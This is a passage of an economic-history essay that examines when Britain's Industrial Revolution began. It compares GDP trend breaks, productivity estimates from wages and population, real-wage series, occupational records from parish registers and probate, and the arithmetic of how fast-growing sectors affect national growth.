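It also rejects the universal sequence, in which a country that has taken off goes on to maturity. In Maddison's figures, Latin America's income per head hardly grew between 1820 and 1870, then grew by 1.8% a year until 1913, which looks like a take-off. But its growth had slowed to 0.8% a year by 1975–2001. Africa's growth fell from 1.8% a year in the third quarter of the twentieth century to 0.2% in the last quarter. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, which tries to rebuild a theory of stages on newer economics, keeps Rostow's more modest idea that policies that help growth at one stage may differ from those that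 help at another.

This evidence is compatible with a lasting rise in growth. Broadberry estimates that British GDP per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. In Easterly's table, British growth is at least 1% a year in every period after 1820. The investment figures don't rule out a break in output within a few decades either, because output growth can rise without a matching jump in investment, as it did in Deane and Cole's own estimates.

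## National output, productivity and wages: where the series break

Economists need a long run of yearly figures to test whether output growth sped up within a few decades. In 2015, Broadberry and four colleagues published a series that goes back to 1270. They built it by adding up the output of farming, industry and services.

Their figures support the gradualists in one respect, because GDP per head in England doubled before any of the famous textile inventions. Crafts and Mills report GDP per head, in 1700 prices, as £6.07 in the early fourteenth century, £8.26 in the 1550s and £12.68 in 1700. But a doubling over four centuries could come from steady growth, one jump or a late acceleration.

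### Fitting a line with bends in it

To tell these apart, Crafts and Mills took the yearly series, extended it to 1913 with older estimates, and fitted a segmented trend. They started with the logarithm of GDP per head, because anything that grows at a constant rate then plots as a straight line. A segmented trend is a straight line that bends at a few chosen dates:

log of GDP per head = *c* + *b* × *t* + *d*₁ × *D*₁ + *d*₂ × *D*₂ + … + error

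Here *t* is the year, and *b* is the initial growth rate. Each *D* is zero until its break date and then counts the years since that date, so each *d* is the change in the growth rate at that break. The error term allows a bad harvest to affect the next few years.

The fitted growth rate is 0.03% a year before 1663. It rises by 0.82 percentage points in 1663, falls by 0.57 in 1707 and rises by 0.76 in 1822. Adding these changes in turn gives the growth rate for each period, from which the doubling times are calculated. Two extra breaks, in 1348 and 1352, allow for a 36% jump in income around the Black Death, with the same growth rate before and after.

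| Period | Growth of GDP per head, % a year | 95% confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | 0.00–0.06 | about 2,300 years |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68–1.00 | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21–0.33 | 257 years |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 0.97–1.09 | 67 years |

GDP per head grew about four-fifths as fast in the late seventeenth century as in the nineteenth, but growth slowed for more than a century in between. The series therefore shows neither a single break nor a slow, steady acceleration. At these rates, GDP per head rose by about 45% in the 44 years after 1663 and by only 36% in the next 115. Growth sped up again in 1822, near the end of the period historians call the Industrial Revolution, but its pace did not change around 1760.

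The narrow intervals make these results look more certain than they are. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and his colleagues' account of the period, because the computer methods that search for breaks were not designed for this kind of trend and usually assume that each year's error is independent of the next year's. The intervals assume that the break dates and the GDP figures are right, so they show only how uncertain the growth rates are, not how likely it is that the true date was 1800 or 1840 instead of 1822.

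The intervals also depend on the assumption that growth was constant between breaks. Crafts and Mills also tried the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve to the data and lets the growth rate change a little every year. The results are similar, with trend growth near zero before the mid-seventeenth century, about 0.3% a year in the eighteenth century and a peak of about 1.25% in the mid-nineteenth. But the standard errors are about 0.8 percentage points, so none of the differences between periods is statistically significant, and even Victorian growth isn't significantly different from zero. Crafts and Mills reasonably think this is too pessimistic, but the estimates are much less precise when the trend doesn't have to be straight between breaks.

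### Why total output shows a larger change

Total GDP, by contrast, grew by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year from 1782 to 1913. Industrial output growth rose from 0.67% to 2.66% a year at the same date. These rates again come from straight trends, but Crafts and Mills found that a curved trend after 1781 fits better. On the curved trend, industrial output growth peaks at 2.99% a year in 1842 (interval 2.43 to 3.55) and total GDP growth at 2.27% in 1857 (1.93 to 2.61).

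The published coefficients for the curved trend imply that total GDP growth jumped from about 0.6% to 1.4% a year in 1781, then rose gradually by another 0.9 points over the next three-quarters of a century. Slightly less than half of the acceleration was therefore sudden, but the model allowed a jump only in 1781.

Growth in total output rose more than growth in output per head because the population was also growing faster. Total GDP growth is roughly the growth of GDP per head plus population growth. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) puts population growth at about 0.36% a year from 1700 to 1770 and 1.13% from 1770 to 1820. Adding these rates to the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century growth of GDP per head (0.27% and 1.03%) gives 0.63% and 2.16%, both close to the measured growth of total GDP. Faster population growth accounts for about half of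 the jump in total growth.

That half matters even though having more people does not in itself make a country richer per person. In a Malthusian economy, the extra people should have made everyone poorer. Crafts cites models in which the pre-industrial population could grow by at most just under 0.5% a year without real wages falling. By 1820, Britain had about 35% more people than that limit would have allowed. In earlier times, an excess of this size would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. So although income per head rose only slightly, the economy had become able to support a much larger population without a fall in wages.

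### Did shocks last longer between 1780 and 1851?

In 1994, David Greasley and Les Oxley looked for the Industrial Revolution in how long shocks to industrial output lasted rather than in how fast output grew. Suppose that output rises 5% above its trend. If the series is "trend-stationary", output returns to its old path. If it is "difference-stationary", the gain is permanent, and output grows from the higher level. Greasley and Oxley found that British industrial output was trend-stationary from 1700 to 1913, except between 1780 and 1851, when it was difference-stationary. They concluded that those seventy years were a distinct epoch.

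The idea has some appeal, because an invention such as the spinning machine has a lasting effect on output, while a good harvest has only a brief one. Crafts and Mills objected that the Industrial Revolution matters for its faster growth, not for the statistical behaviour of shocks. They also thought that Greasley and Oxley had compared output with the wrong trend. If growth is speeding up, output moves away from any straight line and doesn't come back, which looks like a series of permanent shocks.

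When Crafts and Mills repeated the exercise with the newer data, they couldn't rule out Greasley and Oxley's claim that shocks to industrial output between 1782 and 1851 were permanent if they assumed a straight trend. They could rule it out with a curved trend, but they ran that test on the whole period from 1782 to 1913. The choice of trend matters even more clearly for GDP per head. Every shock looks permanent if one fits a single straight line from 1663 to 1913, but shocks fade within each segment if the line bends in 1707 and 1822. The test can't settle whether the period was an epoch, because its result depends on the shape of trend the economist assumes.

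Greasley and two other co-authors returned to the question in 2013 and found breaks in 1582 and 1853. They required exactly two breaks in a series running from 1270 to 2011, so the fast growth of the twentieth century affected where the breaks fell. Crafts and Mills call this analysis superficial and point out that Greasley's team didn't report growth rates for the three segments. The complaint is fair, but Crafts and Mills don't show that a formal search would choose their own dates. The two pairs of estimates differ by 81 years for the earlier break and 31 years for the later one, and the two teams agree only that growth rose at least twice.

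### Reading productivity from wages and population

In a Malthusian economy, productivity can rise while GDP per head stays flat. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore tried to measure productivity directly from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for these centuries.

They start from the demand for labour. Land is fixed, so as the number of workers grows, each extra worker adds less to output, and employers will pay less. In logarithms:

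*w* = constant + *a* − *α* × *l*

Here *w* is the real wage, *l* is the number of workers, *a* is productivity, and *α* measures how steeply wages fall as workers become more plentiful. Wages and population move along a single curve unless productivity changes. When productivity rises, the curve shifts up, and employers can pay the same number of workers more.

To find the slope, they used the Black Death, which changed the number of workers for reasons that had nothing to do with productivity. They compared wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages down. This gives an *α* of 0.70, which means that a 1% increase in workers lowers the wage by about 0.7%.

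Once the slope is known, productivity accounts for whatever change in wages population does not explain. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With an *α* of 0.70 and no change in productivity, this growth would have cut real wages by about 57%. Wages rose, so on this simple model productivity must have more than doubled.

The method assumes that employers paid workers what they added to output. If employers always paid, say, a fifth less than that, the results wouldn't change. But if workers gained bargaining power over time, their higher wages would look like higher productivity. The measure also includes anything else that shifts the curve, such as better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation.

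Bouscasse and colleagues allow productivity growth to change twice. They fix one break at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution and use the data to estimate which decade between 1550 and 1800 had the other. The most likely decade is the 1600s, but in the simple model there is only a 59% chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680.

A start in 1600 is compatible with the bend that Crafts and Mills put in 1663, because the population was still growing in the early seventeenth century, so productivity could rise for decades before income per head did. The early date also matters for explanations of growth because, if it is right, growth began well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with making property secure enough for people to invest.

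### How much depends on land

The later break is much less certain. Its size depends on what else the model includes, as these estimates of productivity growth per decade show (95% ranges in brackets).

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% (2–10) | 19% (17–22) |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% (1–5) | 16% (11–20) |
| Capital added, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% (1–4) | 5% (3–8) |

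In the first two models, growth after 1810 is about five times as fast as before. In the third, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, it is two and a half times as fast, and the ranges for the two periods overlap.

The reason is that coal-fired steam engines loosened the limits that land had set on Wrigley's organic economy. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760 even though labour and capital grew enormously, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer that land had become less important to production. They estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760, but by only 0.29% in 1860. Over the same century, the fall in wages caused by 1% more workers shrank from about 0.7% to 0.45%. Because population growth lowered wages less, their model can explain the rise in wages with less productivity growth.

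Productivity is also harder to define when the importance of land changes, because the comparison between two decades depends on which decade's mix of land, labour and capital is used. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate how much more the newer technology would produce with the earlier decade's inputs, repeat the calculation with the later decade's inputs, and average the two results.

A smaller productivity break does not mean that less happened after 1810, since wages and population are the same in all three models. The models differ in how much of the improvement they count as productivity and how much as an escape from the limits of land. Bouscasse and colleagues say that this is a matter of how detailed a model one wants. Someone who regards replacing horses with steam engines as a productivity gain could reasonably prefer the larger break.

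The preferred model calls for caution for two reasons. First, it holds the importance of land constant until 1760, when figures for the capital stock begin. But coal already supplied half of all energy by 1700, so land may have been losing importance for a long time, and some of the productivity growth measured after 1600 may reflect that change instead. Second, the estimated importance of land looks high. Landowners received about 22% of national income in 1770, according to the estimates that Crafts uses. The model's estimate need not match this share if land and labour are poor substitutes, but when Bouscasse and colleagues adjust their simple model for this, they still get a share of 46%. The evidence that land became less important is stronger, since its share of income had fallen to 8.5% by 1860.

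### The same paper in 2021, 2023 and 2025

The effect of these choices is visible in successive versions of the paper.

| Version | Date of later break | Growth per decade before it | Growth per decade after it | Rise in productivity, 1500–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 1810 | 4% | 18% | 440% |
| November 2022 | 1760 | 3% | 4% | – |
| March 2023 | 1760 | 3% | 6% | 130% |
| Published article, 2025 | 1810 | 2% | 5% | 95% |

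In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues left capital out of their main model and held the importance of land constant. They chose both break dates by comparing how well different pairs of dates fitted the data, and 1800 was the only serious alternative to 1810. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution "was revolutionary" and that their results were closer to Deane and Cole's than to those of Crafts and Harley, whose lower estimates had weakened the case for a spurt.

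Bouscasse and colleagues' November 2022 slides describe only a "slight increase" in productivity growth in 1760, and credit the falling share of land with letting the economy grow faster. The March 2023 version has a somewhat larger increase at the same date. The article published in 2025 moves the break to 1810 and calls the rise in productivity growth "gradual". Part of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 results probably arises because the 2023 version allows for changes in the number of days people worked each year, while the main 2025 model doesn't. When the 2025 article does allow for them, it estimates productivity growth of 3% and 6% per decade, the same rates as in 2023.

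The same three economists, using largely the same wage and population figures, went from supporting a sharp break to something near the gradualist reading as they made their model more realistic. But every version has zero growth before 1600 and growth starting at about that date, so the seventeenth-century break is the better supported of the two breaks.

### Clark's series

Gregory Clark, whose case for a sharp break rests on productivity, built the main rival series from incomes instead of output. If workers, landowners and owners of capital all earn more in real terms for the same inputs, the economy must be producing more from those inputs. Productivity growth is therefore a weighted average of the growth in real wages, rents and returns on capital.

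Oddly, productivity in Clark's series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. That would mean that all the progress from 1600 to the age of railways only made up for earlier losses. Robert Allen, by contrast, estimates that productivity in English farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series, if real, imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy.

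Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which Clark corrected in 2016. According to their published article, the error produced a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. The rest of the disagreement comes from different figures for wages, rents and returns, and from the weights given to each. A series with such large unexplained swings is a weak basis for dating a change of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Even Clark's income figures show slow growth per head from about 1600, and Crafts and Mills note that this makes the later break less sharp.

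The income method gives more sensible results for the industrial period, where the data are better. Crafts calculated TFP growth both ways. He got 0.32% a year for 1770–1800, 0.38% for 1800–1830 and 0.64% for 1830–1860 from output and inputs, and 0.35%, 0.54% and 0.83% from wages, profits and rents. The two methods should agree exactly, so the gap between them, which is as large as 0.19 points, gives some idea of the errors in the data. Both show growth speeding up gradually, with the fastest growth after 1830. The preferred model of Bouscasse and colleagues implies growth of about 0.5% a year after 1810, while the versions with constant land imply 1.6% or more. Crafts's estimates fit the preferred model far better.

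### The late rise of real wages

Real wages were the last series to break. In Clark's figures for unskilled building workers, wages slipped slightly between 1730 and 1800 and then rose sharply. In the series by Charles Feinstein and Robert Allen, wages stagnate for a few decades longer. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" because Engels claimed that industrialists were taking the gains while workers stayed poor. Some economists now cite it as a warning about what AI might do to wages.

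Crafts compared Allen's wage series with the newer GDP figures. In this table, every series starts at 100 in 1770. "Buying power" is earnings adjusted for the prices workers paid, and "product wage" is earnings adjusted for the prices of everything the economy produced.

| Year | GDP per worker | Buying power of earnings | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
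| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 |

The buying power of earnings grew by 0.30% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.15% from 1800 to 1830 and 1.01% from 1830 to 1860. At those rates, it rose by about 14% in the sixty years before 1830 and about 35% in the thirty years after.

GDP per worker rose by only 16% in the fifty years to 1820, so on these figures there was little extra output for capitalists to take, although Engels blamed them for the pause in wage growth. Wages did lag behind output between 1820 and 1840. Crafts thinks this was largely because cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought. An employer selling cloth at falling prices could be paying out the same share of his revenue in wages even though those wages bought little more bread.

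The product wage is the right measure for working out how income was divided. By that measure, labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits' share rose from 17% to 31%, mainly because landowners' share fell. Allen's estimates are much closer to Engels's view, with labour's share falling from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. He had to use the buying power of earnings instead of the product wage, because a suitable price index for total output didn't exist when he wrote.

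Bouscasse and colleagues instead argue that rapid population growth held wages down while productivity rose. Allen also considers population growth a necessary part of the explanation, but adds that capital accumulated slowly. These accounts overlap, and together they explain the pause in wage growth better than greed alone would. The slow productivity growth that Crafts estimates left only small gains to share among a growing population.

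The length of the pause is uncertain because economists disagree about how much wages rose. Between 1780 and 1840, real earnings rose by 12% according to Feinstein, 18% according to Allen, 35% according to Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and 46.5% according to Clark. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, but he doesn't explain why. Wages broke upwards soon after 1800 if Clark is right, but closer to 1830 if Feinstein or Allen is.

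### Which breaks hold up

The evidence for an early change is surprisingly strong for such poor records. Broadberry's output figures and the wage and population data that Bouscasse and colleagues use come from mostly different sources, and both point to growth starting in the seventeenth century. The two starting dates differ by about sixty years, and Crafts and Mills's figures suggest that growth later lost much of its early speed.

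The nineteenth-century change is also real, but its date depends on the measure. Total output and industrial production turn upwards in the early 1780s, GDP per head in about 1822, and the buying power of wages somewhere between 1800 and 1830. None of the per-head series turns in 1760. Growth in total output more than tripled, which could be read as a sudden break, but even its curved trend does not peak until 1857.

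The choice of model matters most for productivity, which grew either two and a half times or about five times as fast after 1810 as before, depending on how the model treats land. The estimates are therefore a poor basis for arguments about how sharply technology improved, as opposed to how much more the economy produced.

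## Occupation records: industrial work before 1750

Historians can use records of people's jobs to study industrialization without first estimating output. In 2003 Wrigley and his Cambridge colleague Leigh Shaw-Taylor began collecting such records for the project "The Occupational Structure of Britain, 1379–1911".

Researchers needed new evidence because economists had relied on "social tables", in which writers such as Gregory King estimated how many families of each rank lived in England. More than half the people in King's table for 1688 are in vague classes such as "cottagers and paupers", who could have worked in almost any trade. Later economists used this one table to produce estimates of farming's share of the workforce as low as 32% and as high as 80%.

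### From a baptism in Darlington to a national share

The baptism register of Darlington, a market town in County Durham, shows how the project works. Shaw-Taylor, in *Was the economy backward before the Industrial Revolution?*, lists the 82 occupations it records for fathers in 1710–17. Weavers appear most often, with 117 baptisms, and there are also 24 woolcombers and 7 bleachers. About 23% of the fathers made textiles.

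The project assigns each occupation to one of three sectors. Farmers, fishermen and miners belong to the primary sector, which produces raw materials. Weavers, shoemakers and builders belong to the secondary sector, which turns materials into goods, whether in a factory, a workshop or a home. Shopkeepers, servants, lawyers and carters belong to the tertiary sector, which provides services. The project then uses each sector's share of the baptisms to estimate that sector's share of the town's working men.

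Estimating occupations for the whole country is much harder than for one town. In the Bedfordshire village of Shillington, 86% of fathers worked in agriculture, so a national figure depends on having the right mix of towns like Darlington and villages like Shillington. From 1813 the law required clergy to record every father's occupation. Before that, they did so only if the local rector or bishop thought it useful. The Cambridge Group's *Male occupations in parish registers* explains that researchers searched all 11,400 Anglican registers and kept a parish only if it gave an occupation for at least 95% of the relevant baptisms. Only 11% of parishes had usable records for the early eighteenth century, and 3% for the mid-eighteenth century. Outside London, there are almost no usable records from before 1700.

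Wills and inventories of dead people's goods fill the gap. *Quantifying historical developments in occupational structures* (Keibek 2016) describes a database of over two million of these probate records, from 46 of the 54 English and Welsh counties. Men with property are overrepresented in probate records, so Keibek used baptism registers to correct for this. For example, if weavers were 10% of the fathers in a county's registers but only 5% of the men in its probate records, each weaver in the probate records would count double. He also applied such weights to earlier decades, which have no usable registers.

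This correction is least secure in the seventeenth century, when most of the change took place. Using an eighteenth-century weight for 1620 assumes that probate records under-represented weavers as much then as they did in the eighteenth century. The assumption fails for farmers, because farms grew larger over time. The project therefore adjusted its early figures for farmers and textile workers, partly using lists of men liable for military service in Gloucestershire and Rutland. Its tests suggest a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way for the primary sector in 1601.

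### When men left farming

The table gives the project's estimates for England and Wales, in percentages. The last column adds women and is much less reliable.

| Year | Primary, men | Secondary, men | Tertiary, men | Secondary, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1601 | 64.6 | 28.0 | 7.4 | 33.5 |
| 1661 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 9.2 | 43.6 |
| 1701 | 46.8 | 41.7 | 11.5 | 47.7 |
| 1741 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 14.3 | 46.0 |
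| 1761 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 14.6 | 44.4 |
| 1801 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| 1817 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 16.1 | 41.6 |
| 1851 | 33.2 | 44.7 | 22.1 | 42.5 |

The share of men making goods rose from 28% to about 42% over the seventeenth century. The number of men in farming fell by about 50,000 over the same period, while the number making goods nearly doubled, from 321,000 to 628,000. The shift into making goods then almost stopped. The share of men making goods was less than one percentage point higher in 1851 than in 1741, and most men who left farming after 1741 went into services or mining.

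Even in the seventeenth century the change was gradual, since the secondary share never rose by more than 3.5 points in twenty years. It had also been rising before 1600, though more slowly, from roughly 16% in 1381 to about 20% in the 1520s. This early growth fits the gradualist reading. But the share stopped growing shortly before the first cotton mills opened, which is unexpected on either reading.

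The project's earlier estimates were similar, with 43% of England's men in agriculture in about 1710, compared with about 45% in the newer figures for England and Wales. Adding Wales probably explains the difference. If about 7% of the men lived in Wales and three-quarters of those worked in agriculture, including them would raise the figure by roughly two points.

The estimates for later dates changed more. *The Occupational Structure of England c.1750-1871*, a preliminary report by Shaw-Taylor, put 40% of men in the secondary sector in 1750 and 42% in about 1815. The newer estimates are already above 43% in the mid-eighteenth century, so even that small rise disappears. The report's figure of 56% for 1871 now looks far too high, since in the newer estimates the share grows by only about half a percentage point per decade between 1830 and 1900.

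### A second count, from wills and apprentices

Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2018), in *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy*, reach a similar date for the move out of farming. They find that the share of English men in agriculture fell rapidly between the early seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. They used nearly 415,000 probate records from 23 English counties and 44,000 from Wales. They also used London guild records, which gave the occupations of 231,552 men whose sons became apprentices in the city.

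Wallis and colleagues corrected for wealth differently from the Cambridge project. In their counties, between 10% and 56% of men's deaths left a usable record. When this coverage was low, the records contained mostly richer men, many of them merchants and others in services. More farmers and craftsmen appeared as coverage rose. Wallis and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of coverage raised farming's share by about 0.1 points and lowered that of services by 0.15. They then calculated what the shares would have been if every man had left a record. For Herefordshire in the 1650s, where coverage was just over 10%, the correction adds almost nine points to farming's share.

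Here are their corrected percentages for men, with mining counted as industry.

| Period | England: farming | England: industry | Wales: farming | Wales: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–19 | 68 | 25 | 80 | 14 |
| 1640–59 | 62 | 28 | 75 | 18 |
| 1680–99 | 53 | 32 | 78 | 15 |
| 1720–39 | 48 | 34 | 70 | 19 |
| 1760–79 | 51 | 31 | 76 | 17 |

England's farming share fell by six percentage points in the first forty years and by nine in the next forty, while Wales changed little. The Cambridge figures show a steadier decline from 1601. The levels are uncertain, because no county had close to full coverage, and Wallis and colleagues consider their sample less representative after 1700. But the fall is hard to attribute to missing records. Wallis and colleagues calculate that farming's true share could have stayed constant over the seventeenth century only if its share among men who left no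 records had risen from 63% to 75%, and nothing else known about the period suggests such a movement into farming.

Clark, whose case for a sharp break assumes a nearly stagnant economy before 1800, had used probate records to reach the opposite conclusion. He and two colleagues estimated that farming employed about 60% of the workforce in both the 1560s and the 1650s. Wallis and colleagues got the same raw shares in the counties that both studies covered. They attribute the disagreement mainly to Clark's omission of London, which grew from 2.6% of England's population in 1550 to 7.5% in 1650, and to his small sample of northern wills. He also did not adjust for testators being older than the average worker, which makes any change appear later than it happened.

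The two research teams agree much less about how far industry grew. In the corrected figures of Wallis and colleagues, industry's share rises by seven points over the seventeenth century, to 32%. The Cambridge project found twice that rise. Some of this gap comes from London, where Wallis and colleagues put a third of men in industry and the Cambridge project puts about 70% in 1711. That difference adds about three points to the national share. The sample used by Wallis and colleagues also lacks much of the Midlands and Yorkshire, where there was a lot of industry, so the Cambridge figure may well be closer to the truth. The apprenticeship records support the direction of change but not its exact size. Both teams also relied heavily on probate records, so their results are only partly independent.

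### Second trades, hand spinners and Scotland

A man recorded as a blacksmith might also have kept cows. Many inventories list both tools and livestock, so critics of the project argued that counting only one occupation per man was misleading. The project's researchers found that inventories, which came mostly from richer households, make second trades look twice as common as they were. They also found that wives, children and servants did most of this extra work. That makes the figures for men more credible, but it also means the figures leave out a great deal of work.

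Women's work is a more serious gap. Darlington's register lists no spinners, although Shaw-Taylor thinks they probably outnumbered the weavers they supplied with yarn. Anglican baptism registers did not give mothers' occupations, and the probate database has a useful occupation for fewer than 1% of the women in it. Shaw-Taylor and Xuesheng You therefore used the censuses of 1851–1911 to calculate the ratio of women to men in each trade. They applied those ratios to earlier years, adjusting them for trades such as textiles where the ratio had clearly changed.

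With women included, the secondary sector's share falls after 1701 instead of staying roughly level, but this result should carry little weight. The estimates imply about 3.4 women for every man in textiles in 1701 and 2.3 in 1761, which would mean that nearly 190,000 women left textile work before Hargreaves's spinning jenny existed. The ratio also falls by almost the same amount every twenty years until 1801, as if it had been interpolated between two dates, so it probably doesn't show when women lost their work. The evidence that women's employment eventually fell is stronger. The University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’* reports Shaw-Taylor's estimate that 60–80% of adult women worked in 1760 and 43% in 1851.

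Despite the word "Britain" in its name, the project has no Scottish data before 1841. Scotland had perhaps a sixth of Britain's people in 1700. If 20% of Scottish men made goods, the share for all of Britain was about 38%, compared with 42% when Scotland is left out.

### What changed if the workforce didn't

If the workforce had largely shifted into industry by 1750, factories must have changed output per worker more than the number of people in industry. In Crafts's 1985 estimates, based on the social tables, industry and mining grew from 23.8% of the workforce in 1759 to 40.5% in 1841. In the Cambridge figures for men, the share rises only from 45.1% to 48.0%. If industrial output grew as Crafts estimated but the industrial workforce grew more slowly, output per worker must have grown faster, by nearly 0.6 percentage points a year using the Cambridge shares. By 1841, output per industrial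 worker would be about 60% higher than Crafts's shares imply.

Shaw-Taylor called his preliminary findings "a spectacular confirmation of the revisionist case", meaning the gradualist one. They confirm that England had a large industrial workforce early, but they also make the later rise in industrial productivity look steeper, which supports the case for a sharp break.

However, output per worker in industry was already growing before the factories. Wallis and colleagues estimate that it grew by 0.90% a year between the 1630s and the 1700s, almost the same as Broadberry's 0.93% for 1759–1851. The comparison probably favours the seventeenth century, because it begins after a long depression in cloth exports and Broadberry's later figure also depends on the social tables.

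Industrial work also moved between counties and from the countryside to towns. The share of Norfolk men working in industry fell from 63% in 1700 to 39% during the eighteenth century as men went back to farming. In Lancashire the share rose from 42% in 1660 to 61% in 1750, largely because the textile trades doubled their share. The preliminary report found no further rise there between 1750 and 1815. Instead, people moved to Lancashire from farming counties, and its population grew by 400% between 1761 and 1851, compared with 50% in Hertfordshire. Keibek reports that half of all secondary-sector workers nationally lived in the countryside in 1700, but only a third did a century later. A weaver's son who moved to Manchester to work in a mill would count in the secondary sector just as his father did, so the sector's share of workers does not capture such moves.

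### Why a workforce share can't date a change in growth

Average output per worker depends on both where people work and how much they produce there:

average output per worker = sum over all sectors of (share of workers × output per worker in that sector)

Crafts and Mills estimate that GDP per head grew by 0.84% a year between 1663 and 1707. Most of that growth must have come from something other than men moving into the secondary sector, such as higher output within each sector or more days of work a year. Suppose a man in the secondary sector produced twice as much as a man in any other sector, and neither figure ever changed. Moving from 28% to 42% of men in the secondary sector would raise average output from 1.28 to 1.42 times that of a man in another sector. That is a gain of 11%, or about 0.1% a year over a century. If he produced only a quarter more than other men, the gain would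 be about 3% over the whole century.

Growth can also speed up while the share of men making goods barely changes, as it did in the early nineteenth century. Spinning machines could even reduce textile employment while yarn output rose sharply. Judged only by the secondary sector's share, the most important change came in the seventeenth century and almost nothing happened around 1822, when growth in GDP per head rose to about 1% a year. The primary sector's share fell quickly again after 1817, from 41% of men to 33% in 1851, but it was mainly services that grew in its place.

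### Did Britain industrialize a century early?

In April 2024 the University of Cambridge announced that Britain had industrialized more than a century before the date given in history books. If industrializing means men leaving farming to make goods, this is largely right for England, although Wallis and colleagues' smaller figures leave some doubt about the scale. It is wrong for Wales and unproven for Scotland. The university also stressed that the project drew on more than 160 million records, but most of these must come from the later censuses. The evidence for 1600–1800 comes mainly from the two million probate records.

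Most people understand industrialization to also include machines, steam power and lasting growth in income, and the workforce figures can't show that those came early. A longer version of the announcement, *Britain began industrializing in the 17th century* (2024), adds that mainly the nature and location of work changed during the Industrial Revolution. This claim is more careful and better supported than the headline. Norfolk's weavers in 1700 worked by hand at home for merchants who sold their cloth, and a century later most of the county's men were farming again.

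## Why fast-growing industries left national growth slow

Between 1780 and 1800, British mills' use of raw cotton grew by 10.8% a year, fast enough to double in less than seven years. GDP per head was growing by only about 0.3% a year on Crafts and Mills's trend, no faster than earlier in the century. Both figures can be right, because cotton was still a small part of the economy.

National growth is an average of the growth rates of all sectors, with each sector counting in proportion to its share of output:

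growth of national output = sum over all sectors of (share of output × growth of that sector's output)

Suppose one sector produces 2% of output and grows by 5% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. National growth is then 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.59%. As the fast sector's share rises, so does the national rate, even though neither sector's own growth rate changes. After about 38 years the fast sector produces 10% of output, and national growth is 0.95%. After about 87 years it produces half, and national growth is 2.75%.

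Suppose the fast sector had also been growing by 0.5% a year until a new machine raised its rate tenfold, to 5%, overnight. National growth would rise by only 0.09 percentage points at first. Crafts's two ways of measuring TFP growth differ by up to 0.19 points, so a change this small would be indistinguishable from measurement error. An economist with only national figures would miss the break and see growth picking up decades later.

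Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, gives the new sector a better start, with 10% of output and growth of 4% a year against 1% elsewhere. It still needs 74 years to become as large as the rest of the economy. He thinks these invented numbers fit Britain rather well, and so finds it unsurprising that the effect on the whole economy took until 1830 or 1840 to appear. (The economist Robin Hanson combines old and new kinds of growth in a similar way for the whole world.)

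Mokyr goes too far in calling an abrupt change in national growth a mathematical impossibility. It is impossible if the change starts in a small sector and growth elsewhere stays the same, but national growth would have jumped if many industries had sped up together. The formula also measures each sector's contribution by its own output alone, although sectors help each other. Mokyr mentions gas lighting, which let craftsmen in old trades work longer hours, and better transport, which carried bricks to builders across the country.

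### Cheaper cloth and cotton's share

The shares in the formula are shares of the value of output, so they depend on prices as well as quantities. In the example, relative prices stayed constant. If the fast sector's goods become cheaper compared with everything else, its share rises more slowly, even though its output still grows by 5% a year.

| Relative price of the fast sector's goods | Years until it is 10% of output | Years until it is half |
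|---|---|---|
| Constant | 38 | 87 |
| Falls 2% a year | 68 | 156 |
| Falls 3% a year | 113 | 259 |
| Falls 4.5% a year | never | never |

In the last row, the price of cloth falls exactly as fast as the sector outgrows the rest of the economy, so the sector's share stays at 2%. National growth stays at 0.59%, however much cloth the mills produce.

Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, reports that the relative price of a standard piece of calico fell to about a fifth of its former level between the early 1780s and the late 1820s, or roughly 3.5% a year. Cotton's share of national income rose despite the falling price, because output grew much faster than 5% a year in the early decades, but textiles of all kinds never made up more than about 15% of national income.

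Cotton was far more prominent in trade. According to Spartacus Educational's *Cotton Industry*, cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in 1784–86 to 48.5% in 1834–36. Judging the economy by its exports would therefore greatly overstate how much of it had changed.

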